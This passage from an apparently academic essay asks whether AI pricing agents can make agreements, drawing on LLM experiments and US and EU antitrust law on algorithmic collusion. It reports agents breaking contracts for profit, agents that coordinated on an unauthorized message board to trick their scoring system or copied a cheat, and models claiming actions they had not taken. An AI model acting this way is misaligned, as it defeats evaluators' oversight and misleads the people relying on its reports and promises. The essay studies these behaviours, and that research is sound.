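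The language models broke the contract for extra profit in 16–90% of episodes with partners that kept to it, depending on the model and the conditions. They still broke it when the terms became easier to meet, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. Direct instructions not to defect, or incentives like those institutions provide, reduced the rate to 2.8–13.1% and also reduced the agents' earnings.

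The agents may have had an agreement even though they breached it. Mike breaks his agreement with Jane by staying in bed, and he could not break it if they had none. But if an agent signs whatever helps it now and ignores the contract when performance is due, the other party can infer very little from its signature. The instructed agents are harder to interpret. They gave up profit to keep to the terms, as a committed party would, but they might have been following their operator's instruction with no regard for what they owed the customer or supplier. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could have the partner release the agent from the contract while leaving the instruction in place. An agent that honours its commitment to the partner should treat the release as ending its obligation.

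### Is writing "agreed" enough?

An exchange of messages meets parts of the philosophers' criteria that prices could not. In Gilbert's account, each party must express willingness to be jointly committed, and this must be common knowledge. If both agents can read the transcript, and each has the information that the other can read it, they have common knowledge in Halpern and Moses's undemanding sense. Unlike a price, a transcript can also contain a promise. The agents can also report that the task is finished, so they could in principle meet Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's definition of a joint persistent goal.

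What remains doubtful is whether the agent is *expressing willingness* when it writes "agreed", or only continuing the conversation in the way conversations usually go. One can test this without settling whether language models have minds. If the word expresses acceptance of an offer, it should depend on the offer, so an agent that says "agreed" to good and terrible terms alike has not accepted either in any useful sense. Sajja and colleagues' results are not encouraging here. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. (People also sign bad contracts, particularly when the future is hard to predict.)

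Saying that it accepts an offer should also change what an agent does later. The experimenter can rewind the conversation, as Fish and colleagues did, and compare what the agent does after accepting with what it does after declining the same offer. She can then make the agreed action slightly unprofitable and see whether the agent performs it, defects silently, or asks to be released. Asking first would be better evidence of an agreement than performing, because it treats the partner's consent as necessary for release. But if the agent loses nothing by asking, it should also wait for an answer before it leaves.

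Agents can collaborate a great deal without clearly accepting any offers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that nobody had authorized, and some coordinated over several days to trick the system that scored them. Messages on such a board could contain real offers and acceptances, but an agent does not agree to anything just by using a method it read there. The same is true of Vaid's agents, which copied a teammate's cheat.

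### Can a model agree with its own copy?

Copies of a model often do the same thing without any contact. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, every seller that used Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and every seller that used Claude at exactly 2.50, in 220 cases each, before any of them had seen a rival's price. Two sellers using the same model would therefore look coordinated, but their opening prices would match because they share a model, without any agreement between them.

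Sellers don't all need to use the same model to keep prices high. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had an average collusion index of 0.92, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 in markets where all four sellers used the same model. Copies of the same model also don't always coordinate more easily than different models do, as shown by a task in which models had to signal whether they had seen a cat or a dog.

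Two copies of the same model, working for different sellers, seem capable of reaching an agreement if they can talk. They read different instructions and sales records, and they profit at each other's expense, so each can hold information the other lacks and can turn down an offer. If both copies had the same information and goals and always produced the same output, neither could refuse what the other proposed. An agreement needs two parties, and in that case the model accepting its own proposal seems no more an agreement than Molly deciding where to have lunch. But people who think very much alike because they share an upbringing can make agreements, and it would be odd if sharing the same weights ruled this out.

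The test has to use a proposal that the copies would not have carried out anyway. If two Gemini sellers exchange messages and agree to open at 3.00, the messages have probably changed nothing. If one proposes 2.05, the other accepts, and both then open at 2.05, the messages have affected their prices in a way that their similarity cannot explain. The test would be stronger still if the second copy sometimes refused, for instance when its private records showed that the price would ruin it.

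### After the context is cleared

A language model produces each reply from its weights and its context, the text it is given. Fish and colleagues' agents had no other memory between periods, so the researchers had them write notes. If two agents agree on a price and an operator then clears one agent's context, that agent's later behaviour cannot depend on the agreement unless a record of it returns to the context.

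For this reason, some promises are impossible to keep from the moment they are made. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to do something later that nothing in the agent's set-up can carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. The paper tested models on 293 requests that invite such promises. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do after the conversation, four smaller open models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making empty commitments or by claiming to have done things they had not. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%. Even with a suitable tool, every model sometimes made a promise without using the tool. So an agent that says "I'll hold this price all month" may have no way of knowing next week that it said so.

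Forgetting does not normally cancel an agreement. If Jane forgets that she agreed to feed Fido, she owes Mike an apology when he reminds her. An experimenter could remind a model in the same way, by showing a fresh copy the transcript and observing whether it resumes its part. But the copy might do so simply because it finds a sensible price in the transcript. The experimenter should therefore show other fresh copies the same transcript with the names changed to those of two different sellers. If these copies behave the same way as the first, the agents are using the record as market information and not as a commitment of their own.

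An agent's record can also be false. Fish and colleagues' agents raised their prices after reading plans they had never written. An agent would probably act on a forged transcript of a deal it never made, and it would have no way to tell from its context that the transcript was forged. A person deceived by a forged contract may carry it out faithfully, but she has not agreed to it. So whether a fresh copy is keeping an agreement depends partly on what happened before its context began.

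This makes it awkward to treat the model in a single conversation as the party to the agreement. The better candidate is the deployed agent, including any records its operator keeps, much as a company remains bound by a contract after the manager who signed it has left. If the operator deletes those records, the agent can keep the agreement only by luck, but its partner may have a copy and can point out what was agreed.

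## How do courts decide whether there was an agreement?

Courts had to distinguish agreements from merely similar conduct long before software set prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute from 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and judges treat all three as requiring an agreement. The defendants are companies, so a court can look for the agreement among their managers without deciding whether a program could be a party to one.

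The US Supreme Court has described an agreement as "a meeting of minds" and as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", but neither phrase separates lawful from unlawful conduct. Suppose one petrol station raises its price in the hope that the station opposite will follow, and it does. Each now understands that the other will keep its price up as long as nobody undercuts. Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (July 2026), points out that the Court's descriptions fit these two stations as well as a secret cartel. Yet the stations have broken no law. In 1993 the Supreme Court described conscious parallelism, the lawyers' name for tacit collusion, as "not in itself unlawful". *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, by Joseph Harrington, concludes that American law bans certain ways of arriving at collusion, chiefly communication, but not collusion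 itself.

### Why tacit collusion is lawful

Judges have mostly defended this on practical grounds. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. In a later case, drivers on the island of Martha's Vineyard sued four petrol stations whose prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than those on nearby Cape Cod. The stations asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices. The court agreed that this would be absurd, since customers need the signs too. The court could instead have set the price of petrol itself, but judges are badly placed to do that.

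Parallel conduct is also poor evidence of an agreement. In Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount (1954), several film distributors refused to give a suburban cinema new releases. Each had a good reason to refuse regardless of what the others did, because downtown cinemas drew bigger audiences. The Supreme Court held that their matching refusals did not establish an agreement.

### What more a court needs

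When there is no direct evidence of an agreement, such as an email, American courts look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. Examples include invitations to collude, private exchanges of information, and conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939) is the classic case. A cinema chain wrote to several film distributors demanding that they make rival cinemas charge more for admission. No distributor had reason to comply alone, but all stood to gain if everyone did. The letter listed every recipient, which helped to make the proposal common knowledge among the distributors, since each could see that its competitors had received it too. They complied, and the Court held that it was enough that they had knowingly joined a plan that invited joint action.

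Even an invitation can be indirect. In United States v. Foley (1979), an estate agent in the Washington area told competitors at a private dinner that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7% and didn't care what they did. Several then raised theirs, and an appeals court upheld their convictions although nobody had promised anything.

Courts have become stricter about cases without such evidence. In 1946 the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among three cigarette makers largely because they raised prices identically while costs were falling. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), it threw out a complaint that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The plaintiffs had described parallel conduct that each company could have chosen by itself, and the Court required facts that suggested an agreement before the case could proceed.

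Two pricing agents that are trained together and exchange only prices provide none of these plus factors, though language-model agents might. Harrington thinks that programs would violate the present rules if they coordinated through messages unrelated to ordinary trade.

### Concerted practices in Europe

The European Union's competition rules prohibit agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. The EU courts require a concurrence of wills for an agreement. The drug company Bayer escaped a fine in 2000 because the court found no such concurrence between it and its wholesalers. Bayer had limited supplies of a heart drug to French and Spanish wholesalers to stop them reselling it in Britain, where it was more expensive. The wholesalers kept buying from Bayer, but they also kept trying to get extra stock to export, so the court could not treat their continued purchases as consent.

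Firms engage in a concerted practice if they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without a finished agreement. They are still allowed to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, so parallel pricing alone is not enough to prove a concerted practice either.

In Eturas (2016), the EU's Court of Justice applied this to software. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared booking system. Its administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the system to make larger discounts harder to give. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or produced other evidence to the contrary, such as a record of giving bigger discounts. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that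 an agency had read it.

The Court let silence count as acceptance, much as de Kenessey's propose-and-challenge procedure does, but only for those who knew about the proposal. That requirement makes the case hard to extend to learning agents. If one seller's agent messaged another's and no employee read the exchange, a court would have to decide whether the agent's information counts as the company's knowledge.

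### What should "agreement" mean?

The American rules have been disputed since the 1960s. Donald Turner, a law professor, wrote in 1962 that nothing in the ordinary meaning of "agreement" excludes sellers who understand each other without speaking. He nevertheless opposed punishing them. If a seller with 99 equal rivals doubles its sales at their expense, each rival loses only about 1% of its business, but if it has two equal rivals, each loses half. Any sensible seller in the smaller market will therefore consider how its rivals would react, and Turner saw no useful way to forbid this.

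Richard Posner, then also an academic, replied in 1969 that tacit collusion resembles a contract made by conduct. If someone advertises a $10 reward for a lost dog, whoever returns the dog is entitled to the money, even if they never promised to search. In the same way, a seller that raises its price makes an offer, and a rival accepts by raising its own. This analogy is plausible for a manager who raises a price to invite others to follow, but less so for a Q-learning agent, whose price is not meant as an offer. Posner later gave up the view. As a judge, he wrote that a firm may lawfully raise its price while counting on its competitors to do the same.

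Louis Kaplow has made the fullest case that the agreement requirement is incoherent. He notes that the courts' formulas cover tacit collusion, and he finds it odd to punish firms for communications that help them do something they may legally do without communicating. He also identifies a "paradox of proof". Collusion is easier when there are few sellers, similar products and visible prices, so these conditions look like evidence of a conspiracy. But sellers in such a market have less need to conspire, since they can coordinate by watching one another. An agreement may therefore be hardest to prove where high prices are most likely. Pricing software that makes silent coordination easier would make this problem worse.

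Kaplow would instead give firms an incentive to price as if they were meeting only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting. In a real market, however, a manager would struggle to work out which price the rule required, and a judge would struggle to check it.

William Page defends a middle category, the *tacit agreement*. Rivals make one if they communicate to clarify their intentions, without exchanging promises, and then act accordingly. The communication must have no significant legitimate purpose, and courts must be able to forbid it in practice. The estate agents' dinner qualifies. Some airline pricing in the 1980s and 1990s arguably does too. Airlines posted future fares in a shared database and used codes to link one route with another. Passengers could not yet buy tickets at those fares, but competitors could see them and respond. The airlines settled with the government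 and gave up most of these practices.

Page's approach explains many cases well, partly because it builds the costs and benefits of a ban into the definition of agreement. That would be a strange way to describe what Mike and Jane did when they arranged to look after the dog. The approach also doesn't make clear how agents that communicate only through the prices they charge could be held liable.

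### Banning the pricing rule

Harrington argues that companies whose programs learn to collude have no agreement under existing American law. The managers chose their software separately and did not foresee the result, and he doubts that a court would accept that the programs understand each other. Instead of looking for an agreement, he proposes banning pricing rules that reward a rival for high prices and punish it for low ones. An expert could check for such rules by reading a program's code or running it on chosen inputs.

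The hard part is to decide which rules to ban. Harrington suggests training programs in simulated markets, finding properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive, and then retraining the programs without those properties to see whether prices fall. He judges a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(program falls under the ban | it is collusive) / P(program falls under the ban | it is competitive)

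A ban that caught 80% of collusive programs and 4% of competitive ones would have a ratio of 20. Even with that ratio, if only 20 programs in 1,000 were collusive, the ban would catch 16 of them and about 39 competitive ones. Harrington accepts that a high ratio is not the only goal, since a very narrow ban could have a high ratio but miss most collusion.

In a toy market with two prices, he would forbid a program to respond to its rival's past prices. He does not recommend this for real markets, where those prices also help a seller estimate demand. The ban would also miss some high prices, because Eschenbaum and colleagues' agents sometimes learned to charge them while seeing only their own last price. Testing is also difficult if a program keeps learning, since the version an expert examines may not be the one that set the suspicious prices.

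Harrington thinks the ban could rest on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. But an appeals court ruled in 1984 that the Commission needed some further sign of wrongdoing, such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A firm that bought learning software to save staff time might have a legitimate reason and no anticompetitive intent.

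### Treating the software as evidence

In 2019, the law professor Michal Gal tried to work within the agreement requirement. She argued that because people choose to design and use an algorithm, that choice can itself be a plus factor if the algorithm makes coordination easier. For example, it would be suspicious if competitors used similar software when better software was available, let one another read their code, or locked their code so that they could not easily change it. Courts would then weigh any benefits. An algorithm that only imitated lawful human pricing would remain lawful.

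Some of these warning signs fit programs that read each other, such as Tennenholtz's, much better than agents that learn from prices. They also require difficult judgements. In a case about MultiPlan, whose software recommends what health insurers should pay doctors, the plaintiffs argued that the insurers had passed over cheaper alternatives. The judge found this the least convincing of their plus factors. Two firms that separately buy different learning programs and let them learn may have done nothing on Gal's list. Gal expected the present meaning of "agreement" to miss many harmful cases.

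### Does learned collusion already count?

Sethi argues that using a collusive program is an avoidable extra step that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement. In Sethi's view, tacit collusion has always been joint conduct, and courts tolerate it only because they cannot reliably identify it or forbid it without harming ordinary trade. Sethi argues that both problems disappear when the strategy is in a program, because experts can test the program and a court can order the firm to replace it.

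For programs that learn by themselves, Sethi proposes running a copy through Calvano and colleagues' forced-price-cut test in a simulated market. If the program systematically punished the cut, the firm could still point to the program's benefits, but would have to overcome a strong presumption against it. A court could then order the firm to remove rivals' past prices from the program's memory, or to penalize collusive strategies in the reward the program learns from.

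Maureen Ohlhausen, who led the Federal Trade Commission in 2017, raised one objection. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and asking whether Bob's conduct would be illegal. By this test, if Bob may watch a rival's prices and match them, so may a program. Sethi replies that programs differ from people in what courts can find out and put right. Nobody can see inside Bob's head to learn why he matched a price, and a court can't order him to forget what he knows about his rivals.

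This reply overstates what the test can show. A program that cuts its price after a rival's cut may be punishing the rival or just competing with it. Nearly all of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs of programs responded to a forced price cut this way, although only one pair was in equilibrium. Their high prices also mostly disappeared when the programs faced new partners, so the result of testing a copy could depend on which opponent the court's expert chose. The memory limit is not a reliable remedy, because Asker and colleagues' agents kept prices far above cost with no memory at all.

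Sethi cites decisions in which a federal appeals court gave two reasons for tolerating conscious parallelism: it is not an agreement in the statute's sense, and courts cannot remedy it. Better testing and remedies would address only the second reason. Sethi answers the first by defining joint conduct through its economic effects, and points to Supreme Court decisions that put substance above form. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it means that two managers could have "agreed" even if neither knew what the other's software was doing.

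### Where the law stands

The easiest cases involve people who use software to carry out a deal they have already made. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in 2015 to agreeing with other sellers to fix prices, which they did with an algorithm.

Most of the recent lawsuits concern competitors that take advice from the same software company. Judges let claims proceed against MultiPlan and against RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, and gave weight to the confidential data that competitors had supplied. But a district court dismissed Gibson v. Cendyn, in which hotel guests accused Las Vegas casino hotels of inflating room rates through shared software, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the dismissal in August 2025. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels remained free to reject its recommendations, though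 Cendyn had advertised that clients accepted 90% of them.

Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) takes the ruling to mean that competitors do not break the law merely by each adopting similar pricing tools. Sethi reads it similarly and thinks the ruling is wrong. But according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*, before the appeal was decided the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another. The remaining question was whether the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The decision is therefore a limited guide to when users of shared software have agreed with each other, and is even less help with separate programs that learned to keep prices high.

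The American Antitrust Institute objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling would put a common and potentially harmful practice beyond antitrust scrutiny. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The denial leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

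A case against Amazon comes closer to a program acting alone. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that an algorithm called Project Nessie predicted when other shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's prices, and reversed the increase if the others did not follow. A judge let the claim proceed in 2024, but as one about unfair conduct by a single firm. Even in this case, Amazon's staff had allegedly designed the strategy. Sethi described the arguments about programs that learn to collude without human help as still only anticipatory.

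Some states have changed the rules. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement or coerce others to follow its recommendations, and the law makes such lawsuits easier to start. New York restricted rent-setting software in 2025, treating some landlords who follow its recommendations as having agreed not to compete. RealPage challenged that law in court, arguing that it could apply to someone who sets rents with a spreadsheet. Both laws are mainly about shared software, so they offer little help when two sellers' separate programs have learned from each other's prices.

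### What the legal test is for

Like a philosopher, a judge wants a definition of agreement that gets the cases right. The judge also needs a rule that managers can follow in advance, whose violation lawyers can prove with the evidence they are likely to have, and that does not deter firms from competing. These aims can make the legal meaning of agreement narrower or broader than the ordinary one. A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can agree on a price in the ordinary sense, but the Supreme Court held in 1984 that they cannot conspire under Section 1, because they were never independent competitors. By contrast, New York can treat a landlord as party to an agreement even if he has never contacted another landlord.

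A court could therefore be right to find no agreement between two learning agents even if a philosopher had shown that there was one, for instance because judges couldn't tell agents that had agreed from honest competitors. A court could also be right to stop two agents from keeping prices high even if they had agreed on nothing, since customers pay the same either way.

There is less reason to call this second pair's conduct an agreement. People can go to prison for price-fixing, and much of the blame for it depends on their having chosen to conspire. Although it is difficult to decide which programs to ban, Harrington's approach works better here because a court could order a company to replace its software without finding that its managers had made a deal they knew nothing about.
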